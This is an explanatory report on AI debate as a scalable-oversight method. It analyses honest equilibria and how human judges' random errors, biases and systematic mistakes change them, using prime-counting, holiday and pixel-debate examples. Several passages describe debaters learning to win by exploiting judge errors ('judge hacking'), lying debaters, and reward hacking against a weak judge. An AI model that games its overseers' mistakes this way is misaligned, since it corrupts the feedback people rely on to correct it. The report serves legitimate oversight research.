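# How boundedly rational human judges change the equilibria of AI debate

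## The debate game and the judge's place in it

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy.

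Any claim about the equilibria of debate depends on the judge. Human judges are boundedly rational. They have limited time, memory and patience, so they rely on shortcuts and make mistakes, some random and some predictable. A debater earns the same reward whether it wins on the merits or because of one of those mistakes.

### Why supervisors need help

Some tasks are easy to supervise because a person can demonstrate them, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Others are beyond the person's ability, but the person can easily recognize a good result; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Supervision becomes hard when a person can neither produce the answer nor tell whether it is right. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it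 will run. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an expert would struggle to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

One response is to have a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's answer. But the second system may be wrong about a flaw, and the person may not be able to tell that either, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to respond. If the replies continue, this becomes a debate. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors know less than either witness but may still be able to tell whose argument is better.

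### The rules, and a holiday

In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

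The judge also needs instructions. Irving and colleagues suggest something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The running example is the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would probably side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's feeling of having heard enough is a poor guide to when to stop, since Bali looked obviously right after Bob's answer and Alaska looked right after Alice's objection.

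Alice and Bob leave many arguments unsaid, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. Alice also can't change her answer to Hawaii halfway through, because that would amount to admitting that Bob had a sufficient reply to Alaska. The full case for or against Bali is a tree of every possible objection and reply, and no person could read all of it. The debaters follow a single path through the tree. That path can stand for the whole because each debater makes its strongest available statement at every turn. If Alice had a better objection than the passport, she would have used it, so her defeat on this path is evidence that she would have lost on the others too. Similarly, a novice watching two masters play the board game Go can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end. Irving and colleagues prove that, with an error-free judge, short debates can in principle settle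 extremely hard questions.

However, the shortcut makes the debate vulnerable to a single error. If the judge wrongly believes that an expedited passport takes two months, Alice wins and the judge reaches the wrong conclusion about the entire holiday. The debate includes no other line of argument that could correct the mistake.

Irving and colleagues base the debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this is true as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

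### The verdict as a training signal

In the original proposal, the judge's verdicts serve mainly to train the systems that give the answers, rather than to help the judge choose an answer to use. Once training is over, the developers can stop the game after the second step, take the answer and skip the debate.

Much current training already relies on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Debate keeps this process but changes what the person sees before choosing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore assesses debate by the quality of the judge's reward labels. Because people's time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. This model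 would presumably learn the judges' habits as well as their good judgment.

When a judge gives a wrong verdict during training, the winning argument becomes more likely in later debates. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, training will reinforce arguments that exploit it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes how human errors made under time pressure pass into the trained system in this way. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation also concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

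*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows the mechanism at work, though with a weaker AI model as the judge. Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises the solution. The judge votes eight times; if six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers also trained Alice without a critic. Her reward kept rising while her answers got worse, because she was learning what the judge would wrongly accept. Winning through the judge's errors rather than by making the better case is called judge hacking. With Bob in the game, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

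### Consultancy, or debate without an opponent

To test whether having an opponent helps, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, a version of the game without one. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single AI system or human expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, where the judge also hears from only one side.

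*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three earlier sets of experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or whether the consultant is hiding it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to bring that evidence up.

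### Honesty as a move in a game

Game theory can help determine whether the incentive is strong enough. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and a payoff is what a player gets at the end. In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. If each debater's payoff is its chance of winning, the payoffs add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either debater's incentives.

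Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show how to reduce a debate with many moves to a small table of payoffs. Once the debaters have given their answers, the argument that follows is itself a zero-sum game, and a given player has the same expected payoff in all of its equilibria. This payoff is called the value of the game. Debaters who will argue as well as possible can therefore look ahead to that value and treat the choice of answer as a single move.

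As an invented example, suppose the judge picks an honest debater over a dishonest one 80% of the time, and tosses a coin when both are honest or both are dishonest. Each cell below gives Alice's percentage chance of winning, followed by Bob's.

| | Bob honest | Bob dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Alice honest | 50, 50 | 80, 20 |
| Alice dishonest | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If Bob is dishonest, Alice gets 80 by being honest and 50 by being dishonest. If Bob is honest, she gets 50 by being honest and 20 by being dishonest. Honesty is her best response whatever Bob does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same holds for Bob. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In this table, the only Nash equilibrium is the one where both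 debaters are honest, which is called an honest equilibrium.

A pair of dominant strategies is always a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria involve no dominant strategy. In those equilibria, honesty may be a debater's best strategy only if the opponent also plays its equilibrium strategy. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, so it is a stronger guarantee, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* aims to provide it.

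So far each debater has used a pure strategy, which is one definite choice. A mixed strategy chooses at random among several options, with a set probability for each. Neither debater needs one in the table above. But suppose there are two styles of lie, and that an honest case beats a technical lie, a technical lie beats an emotional one, and an emotional lie beats the honest case, each by 80 to 20. Every pure strategy then loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the only equilibrium, each debater mixes all three equally and so is honest a third of the time.

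### The judge as a rule

All of these results depend on the judge. Honesty would still be dominant if the 80 in the table were 55, but at 40 dishonesty would be dominant, and two perfectly rational debaters would both lie. At exactly 50, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, so training favors neither honesty nor dishonesty.

The judge response function generalizes that number. If t is the transcript of a debate, J(t) is the probability that the judge picks Alice after reading it. Alice's payoff is J(t) and Bob's is 1 − J(t). The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues collect are in effect an estimate of J(t). A consultant faces the same sort of function and looks for whatever raises it, with no opponent trying to lower it.

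In the standard model, the judge receives no payoff. Kovařík and Carey recommend treating the judge as a parameter that fixes the payoffs and some of the rules, "not as a player in the debate game." If the judge asks questions, they would model the questioner as a chance player with a fixed strategy, like dice. Changing the judge therefore changes the game, even if the debaters and the question stay the same.

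In the original paper's one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained in advance to recognise handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, each claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. The researchers held the judge fixed while they computed the debaters' best play. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of debates. The debaters' strong play also found where this particular judge was easiest to fool. Its errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the winning lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 passing as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only non-black pixels.

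A human judge's behavior is less fixed than a classifier's. Someone who has judged a hundred debates may grow wary of a trick that fooled them in the first ten, so holding J constant makes sense only if judges change more slowly than the debaters learn.

### Four ways for a judge to be wrong

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in their theory are "limited but free of error". Human judges make errors, and the kind of error matters because different kinds affect J differently.

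Some errors are random, as when a tired judge misreads a line and decides a debate differently than they might have on another day. Random error moves J closer to a coin flip, but the better case still wins more often than not. Game theorists often model such mistakes with quantal response, in which mistakes are rarer the more they reduce the player's expected payoff.

A judge with limited strategic reasoning fails to ask why a debater chose to show this evidence and not some other. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's toy model has this limitation. It draws the right conclusion from each fact but treats the facts as if they had turned up independently, when two interested parties selected them. Level-k models describe such players by how many steps of reasoning about each other's expectations they can manage.

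A judge is biased when something other than the truth consistently pulls the verdict in one direction. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side might use jargon, padding, fallacies or anchoring (introducing a slanted idea early). On average, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whichever side was right. The study kept only debates in which the device also swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Still, if an honest debater would otherwise win 55% of debates, a shift of that size towards a lying opponent would reduce this to about 46%, making lying the better strategy unless the honest debater used the same devices. A debater can also bias a judge without saying anything false. As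 *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out, the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it.

The last kind is reliable error on certain questions, like the judge who is sure that an expedited passport takes two months. A UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes the human judge as an oracle that takes a question and returns an answer drawn from a probability distribution. Asking repeatedly averages out random noise, but an oracle that is systematically wrong about a question gives the same wrong answer each time, so a protocol has to work without asking that question. A dishonest debater, however, has an incentive to steer the argument towards it. Both sides can use jargon, but this sort of error helps only the side that needs the false answer. The distinction between bias and reliable error isn't always sharp,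 since a biased prior belief becomes a reliable error if no argument can shift it.

Each of these errors faces a harder version of the test in the table. An error passes if an honest debater still wins at least half the time against the best dishonest strategy that a judge with that error allows. The test distinguishes errors that leave honesty the best strategy from those that reward a debater for learning to exploit the judge.

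## What the honest equilibrium requires of the judge

Irving and colleagues start from the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, gets close to such an equilibrium and stays there, and that the resulting debaters are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

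The starting claim is partly about the judge, because a refutation only works if the judge accepts it. The same lie can be easy to refute in front of one judge and impossible to refute in front of another.

### Debate before a perfect judge

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human with H, an algorithm that reads a statement and outputs true or false. H runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Alone, H can solve only problems in the class P, those solvable in polynomial time. If an AI system proposes solutions and H checks them, together they can solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

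With an opponent, Alice wins if she can make a statement to which Bob has no reply that persuades H to rule against her. Each extra turn adds another layer of moves and replies. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves.

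The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a polynomially long debate gives the right answer. The proof uses a textbook result that every such problem can be rewritten as a sequence of alternating moves followed by a quick check. The debaters make the moves, and the judge does the check.

In the theorem, the judge is chosen to fit the problem, but a human judge's verdicts determine which problem the debaters solve. If the person disagrees with H about some statements, optimal debaters will still play perfectly, but they will solve the problem defined by that person's verdicts.

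### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting the primes up to some huge number. Checking whether a single number is prime is fast, but there are far too many numbers to check. So Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left.

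In a small, made-up version of the debate, Alice claims there are 19 primes up to 64. There are 18, and she has wrongly counted 57, which is 3 × 19.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 |

Until the last row, the judge only has to check that Alice's figures for the two halves add up to her previous figure. In the last row, the judge must correctly decide whether 57 is prime, and many people would wrongly say it is. A judge who makes only this mistake among the numbers up to 64 is right 98% of the time, but Alice still wins with her false count of 19. An honest Alice can also lose if the judge mistakes a prime for a composite number, because Bob can steer the debate to that prime.

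More efficient versions of debate depend even more on the judge's final check. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a long computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then three more bits for the step's claimed result and its two inputs. For an input of a million bits to the computation, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits in total. This saves a lot of human time, but the whole verdict then depends on one substantive decision.

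The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that finding the flaw in an argument may take far more computation than producing the argument. If Bob can't find the false half, even an error-free judge won't help. Later protocols are designed to relax this requirement.

### Belief bias and the threshold

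Irving and colleagues worried about human judges from the start. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that the judge rejects, even though both debaters know they are true. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion rather than by its logic. Strong debaters would presumably learn to influence this bias, which helps debate if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurts it otherwise.

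Irving and colleagues said that, above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' ability should limit debate in practice. They left open whether people are above that threshold. If people aren't, they suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, changing their instructions, or at least finding out which questions they can't be trusted with.

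The theorem doesn't locate this threshold, because it covers only judges who make no errors. Average accuracy is probably not the right measure either, given what one mistake about 57 can do. A majority vote would correct that mistake only if most people didn't share it. Irving's 2025 *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* still treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

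*Confirmation Bias* provides some later evidence of how persistent the bias can be. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people GPT-4's answers to hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and asked them to check the answers online. After their research, participants were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Nobody argued against the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an opponent would have changed participants' minds.

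The 2018 paper left several other questions to experiment. One is whether people can follow the debates. Two systems debating a proof thousands of pages long might narrow their dispute to a single inference, full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge might still be able to check the logic, but Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy. Another question is whether judges settle on a view or keep swinging towards whoever spoke last, which experimenters can measure by asking for an opinion after each statement. A third is whether debaters that are only close to optimal would still try to be honest.

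### An early test with a flawed judge

The digit experiment was a first test of strong debaters with a judge that makes mistakes. The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations before each move, and they could consult the judge as often as they liked. One debater always argued for the true digit and the other always lied. Irving and colleagues ran the game with either four or six pixels, both with and without a rule that the liar must name its false digit in advance.

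| | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six pixels | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, most of the benefit came from the liar's commitment to a digit. An uncommitted liar wins if the judge ends up favouring any wrong digit, so the honest debater has to rule out all nine at once. If the liar has committed to 8, the honest debater can use every pixel to show that the image isn't an 8. The test still favoured the committed liar, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine lies and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any lie succeeded. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first, barely better than showing the judge random pixels.

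These averages don't show that successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Someone who tested this judge only on random pixels would have a reasonable estimate of its error rate but little idea which lies would succeed.

The ban on revealing black pixels probably contributed. A black pixel where an 8 would be white disproves an 8, and the image had such pixels, but the debaters couldn't show them to the judge. With this judge and these rules, lying was sometimes easier than refuting the lie.

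Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Two human debaters could say anything they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult for people who knew the game, but the researchers left a formal test for later.

### Debates about features

Kovařík and Carey generalise the digit game into what they call feature debate. A world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is what value some function of those features takes, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each gives an answer. Each debater reveals one feature per round for N rounds. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about individual features because the opponent would point them out and the judge could check.

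The judge starts with a correct prior, meaning that its initial probabilities match how often each kind of world really occurs. It updates correctly on each feature, but has the patience for only 2N of them. If b is the judge's final estimate, Alice's payoff is

|b − Bob's answer| − |b − Alice's answer|,

and Bob's is the negative of this. A debater therefore does best by predicting what the judge will end up believing. The debate promotes truth, in Kovařík and Carey's terms, when this prediction coincides with the true answer.

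Debate always reaches the correct answer if that answer depends on no more than N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, this is no longer guaranteed. The error can be as large as 1, the maximum, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- **Unfair questions** need more evidence on one side than the other. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven bolts are sound, and the debate lasts ten rounds. The honest debater shows ten sound bolts while the opponent talks about the paint. If the judge's prior makes a sound bolt vanishingly unlikely, it still concludes that the bridge is unsafe, so both debaters do best to say so from the start.
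- **Unstable questions** can flip with every new fact, as when the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1. With one feature hidden, a judge with an even-handed prior is stuck at 1/2. If the judge expects most features to be 0, it is instead confident after every statement and keeps changing its mind.
- **Distracting questions** let a debater raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, like the passport and the expedited service. The honest side has to spend a turn on the fix, or several turns if the explanation is complicated, and the judge may run out of patience first.

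The bridge example also works only if the judge doesn't think about the debaters' motives. A judge who asked why a debater would spend ten turns on the bridge's paint while arguing that the bridge is unsafe could probably guess that the last bolt was fine.

One practical check that follows from the model is to run the debate twice, reversing the order of speakers the second time. If the judge's final estimate changes by δ, the worst-case error is at least δ/2. But a small change doesn't show that the error is small. In the bridge example, the judge gives the same wrong answer whoever speaks first.

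Debate does better when the features are independent pieces of evidence. The judge can then add up their strengths in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means 50% and larger positive numbers mean greater confidence. Each side presents its strongest evidence first, and there is only one equilibrium answer. In an invented example, the evidence in favour has strengths 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the evidence against has strengths 2 and 2, and the prior is 0. The full evidence adds up to +3, or about 95%. A one-round debate ends at 3 − 2 = +1, or 73%. A two-round debate ends at 4 − 4 = 0, or 50%, and the judge reaches 95% only after five rounds. So a longer debate can be less accurate than a shorter one, even when the judge handles each piece of evidence perfectly.

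Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, though they warn that a biased judge might make their worst cases normal. They suggest giving the judge a wrong prior and recalculating. In the example above, a prior that is off by 3 in the wrong direction leaves the judge at 50% after hearing everything. The debaters present the same evidence as before, but their best answer is now 50% too, because they are rewarded for matching the judge.

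### What to tell the judge

The judge also needs instructions for deciding debates, and these are hard to write. They have to make truth-telling the equilibrium. They also have to reward improvement while the debaters are still bad at debating, or training may never get near the equilibrium. And a person has to be able to follow them both early in training and at equilibrium.

Suppose the debaters must add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. As in the prime example, the honest strategy is to state the total, then the subtotal for each half, and so on down. Suppose also that the judge votes for whoever seems right. Alice says the total is 340 and refuses to elaborate. Bob says it is 350, made up of 200 and 150. The judge can confirm that 200 and 150 make 350, but cannot tell whether either subtotal is correct. If the judge distrusts both debaters, Bob has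 gained nothing by elaborating and has given Alice two more claims to attack.

Trusting the debaters causes a different problem. If Alice answers first and usually gives the true answer, the judge has a reason to side with her before Bob says anything. Even catching her in one false subtotal wouldn't show that Bob's total was right. Assigning sides at random would remove that reason, but then the debaters would no longer choose whether to be honest.

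A judge's distrust can also sustain itself. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a model of competitive debate whose worst equilibrium is "babbling", in which the debaters' messages carry no information about the truth and the judge is no more accurate than without a debate. This counts against the hope that every Nash equilibrium is honest.

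Other simple rules fail too. If the judge accepts every unanswered claim, the last speaker wins. If the judge rules against the first debater caught in a falsehood, the safest strategy is to say as little as possible.

The judge's trust in a claim should depend on how much debate is left. With no turns left, the judge makes a best guess. With turns remaining, the judge assumes that a debater could have defended an unchallenged claim in the time available. If Alice disputes a subtotal, the debate moves to that subtotal, and the result there decides the winner. Under this rule, Bob beats Alice if she stays silent, because he has justified his total and she has neither justified hers nor challenged his. Training can start with debates over two numbers, which give a reliable signal from the first day. Once debaters handle those well, the judge has grounds for trusting unchallenged claims about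 four numbers, then eight.

This seems to answer the objection for sums, but it's less convincing for questions that are harder to divide into parts. Early in training, a claim may go unchallenged because the opponent is incompetent. Later, silence shows only that the opponent didn't expect to gain much from a challenge. How much a judge should infer from that silence is an open question.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a version of the problem in which the judge can verify every argument and announces a rule in advance. In its example, a politician asks two economists for four historical cases each on the effects of raising the minimum wage. One economist has 32 cases and the other has 8, so both can easily supply four. But the politician could announce a preference for cases from countries with seven-letter names. This has nothing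 to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to be able to satisfy it. With a well-chosen set of such preferences, the politician can identify the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time, provided each economist knows which cases the other has.

Finding good rules is hard in general, and even deciding whether a perfect one exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every case. The rule in the example also covers about 65 million possible submissions from each economist, so the politician would need a computer to apply it. The politician would also have to accept the result even when the losing economist's four cases seemed more convincing.

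## Judges who err at random: quantal response

The PSPACE theorem assumes a judge who never errs. The simplest way to relax that assumption is to add random error to otherwise sound judgment. Economists have measured such errors in laboratory games since the 1990s.

### A formula for noisy verdicts

The formula grew out of experiments on perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter are seldom wrong when one is much brighter, but they are close to guessing when the two are nearly equal. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) models this by adding a random shock to the true intensity of each light. The person names whichever light has the larger total.

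A judge who compares two cases is in much the same position. The truth edge, Δ, is how much stronger the honest side's case looks to the judge than the dishonest side's, before any random error. If the shocks to the two cases are independent and follow the same extreme-value distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve), the honest side wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ)).

Economists call this the logit response, and λ is the judge's precision. At λ = 0, every verdict is a coin flip. When λ is large, the judge almost always picks the stronger-looking case. The table gives the honest side's chance of winning.

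| Truth edge | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.5 | 52% | 62% | 73% | 92% |
| Δ = 1 | 55% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| Δ = 2 | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Logit is one form of quantal response, since it makes mistakes with large payoff losses rarer than mistakes with small ones. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) uses the same formula to describe the audience of a single sender who decides what to reveal.

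*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied the idea to games, with expected payoffs in place of the brightness of the lights. Players' errors then depend on each other, because each player's expected payoffs depend on how often the others err. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), everyone responds quantally and has correct beliefs about the others' error rates. As λ goes to infinity, a logit QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium.

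In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 12 and a lone cooperator nothing. A player earns 5 more by defecting if the other cooperates, and 4 more if the other defects, so nobody cooperates in the Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, calculate that each player cooperates about 15% of the time at λ = 0.4 and almost never at λ = 4.

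A debate judge has no payoff and no opponent, so the judge responds quantally to the arguments, like the person comparing two lights. We need the equilibrium part of QRE only when the debaters make mistakes too.

### Where the noise might come from

The same formula can describe three different situations. The noise may come from within a single judge, who might misread a line when tired. It may come from differences between judges, if each has steady tastes but the debaters don't know which judge they will get. Or the verdict may only look random to the researcher, whose model leaves out whatever caused it. Goeree and colleagues note that economists usually have this last situation in mind.

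The formula doesn't distinguish these situations, but the majority vote that Irving and colleagues suggested affects them differently. If each judge picks the honest side 55% of the time and the judges err independently, a majority vote of nine judges picks it 62% of the time, and a vote of 101 judges picks it about 84% of the time. The vote doesn't correct errors that the judges share, such as the belief that 57 is prime.

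The rule for turning votes into a reward also matters. Kenton and colleagues reward Alice with her share of eight votes. This makes the reward steadier, but the honest side's average is still 0.55 of the prize. Giving the whole prize to the majority's choice raises that average to 0.62 with nine judges.

### Which equilibria survive

Suppose a judge reaches a verdict in the usual way, but a slip of the pen reverses it with probability η. A side that would have won with probability P now wins if it deserved the verdict and no slip occurred, or if it didn't and one did. Its chance becomes

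(1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = η + (1 − 2η)P.

Suppose a debater would win with probability P, but the judge reverses each verdict with a fixed probability η. The debater then wins with probability (1 − η)P + η(1 − P), which is 0.74 when P = 0.9 and η = 0.2. When η is below 0.5, the reversals multiply every payoff by the same positive number and add a constant. This doesn't change which strategy is best against any pure or mixed strategy the opponent might use, so all the equilibria survive, including the mixed ones. At η = 0.5, each debater wins half the time whatever they argue. Above 0.5, a debater is more likely to win by making the case that an error-free judge would be more likely to reject.

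This result requires η to be the same for every transcript. If a debater can raise η by confusing the judge, the game has to include doing so as a strategy.

Logit noise is less uniform because it changes close verdicts more often than clear ones. It still preserves the pure equilibria of the game in which each debater tries to look as strong as possible relative to the other. In such an equilibrium, neither debater can increase its relative strength by changing strategy alone, so if the chance of winning always rises with relative strength, neither can increase its chance of winning either. The same argument works in reverse, so the noise creates no new pure equilibria. The argument holds for any strictly increasing response, logit or not, but it assumes that each pair of strategies leads to one definite difference in strength.

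Mixed equilibria can move. Here is an invented example, in which the numbers show how much stronger Alice's case looks than Bob's:

| | Bob attacks the evidence | Bob attacks the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues honestly | 3 | −1 |
| Alice lies | −1 | 1 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable here, because one debater always wants to switch. In equilibrium Alice chooses her probability of honesty, p, so that Bob's two attacks work equally well. If her chance of winning rose in a straight line with the difference in strength, this would require

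3p − (1 − p) = −p + (1 − p),

so p = 1/3. Under logit with λ = 1, the 3 becomes a 95% chance of winning, the 1 becomes 73%, and each −1 becomes 27%. Solving the same equation with these numbers gives p of about 0.40. The S-shaped curve flattens towards its ends, so a lead of 3 adds only about twice as much to Alice's chances as a lead of 1.

Alice is honest about a third of the time at very low precision, where the curve is almost straight, and half the time at very high precision, where only the sign of the lead matters. So judges who agree about which case is stronger can still induce different amounts of honesty, just because some are noisier than others. This doesn't happen in the earlier, symmetric example with two styles of lie, where each debater is honest a third of the time at any positive λ.

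### Weaker incentives

A judge's random errors can nearly eliminate the incentive to play an equilibrium without eliminating the equilibrium itself. In a debate where both debaters choose whether to be honest, suppose Δ = 1 when an honest debater faces a dishonest one, and each debater has an even chance of winning otherwise. At λ = 2, honesty raises a debater's chance of winning by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88 against a dishonest opponent and from 0.12 to 0.50 against an honest one. At λ = 0.2, the gain is only 0.05. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, but a system that has to learn this from verdicts would need nearly 60 times as many at λ = 0.2 as at λ = 2.

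Now suppose honesty costs a debater a tenth of the prize, perhaps because the truth takes longer to explain and training penalises length. Honesty then pays only if

1 / (1 + exp(−λ)) − 0.5 > 0.1,

which means that λ must be above ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Below that, lying is dominant, even though the judge still prefers honest cases. The gain from honesty can never exceed 0.5 in this game, so if honesty costs more than half the prize, even an error-free judge can't make it pay.

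Flipped verdicts have a similar effect. If a judge reverses a fraction η of verdicts, a gain from honesty of 0.3, as in the first table of this report, shrinks to 0.3(1 − 2η). Once η exceeds a third, a payoff penalty of 0.1 for honesty is enough to make lying the better strategy.

Trained debaters won't optimise perfectly either. Suppose they respond quantally to their own chances of winning, with a precision of 10. When the judge's precision is 2 and honesty doesn't reduce a debater's payoff, each debater is honest with probability 1/(1 + exp(−10 × 0.38)), or 98%. When the judge's precision is 0.2, this falls to 62%. If honesty reduces a debater's payoff by a tenth of the prize, these probabilities fall to 94% and 38%.

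The judge's errors and the debaters' errors compound. If honesty carries no penalty, two perfectly rational debaters would tell the truth before either judge, and the true answer would always win. With the quantal debaters, the true answer wins about 99% of debates before the precise judge and 65% before the noisy one.

The debaters' errors don't compound in this game. The gain from honesty is the same whatever the opponent does, so a debater has no reason to respond to the other's mistakes. In many other games, players do have a reason to respond, and small errors can then grow into large ones.

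Errors may also accumulate over the turns of a debate. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends QRE to games with several moves. In this version, agent QRE, players can err at every move and take into account that they may err again later. In the debate over the count of primes up to 64, Bob has to pick the false half six times in a row. If he is right 95% of the time at each step, he gets all six right 74% of the time.

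### Estimating precision from choices

Researchers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If honest debaters with Δ = 1 win 73 of 100 debates, the estimate is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. With only 100 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 1.5.

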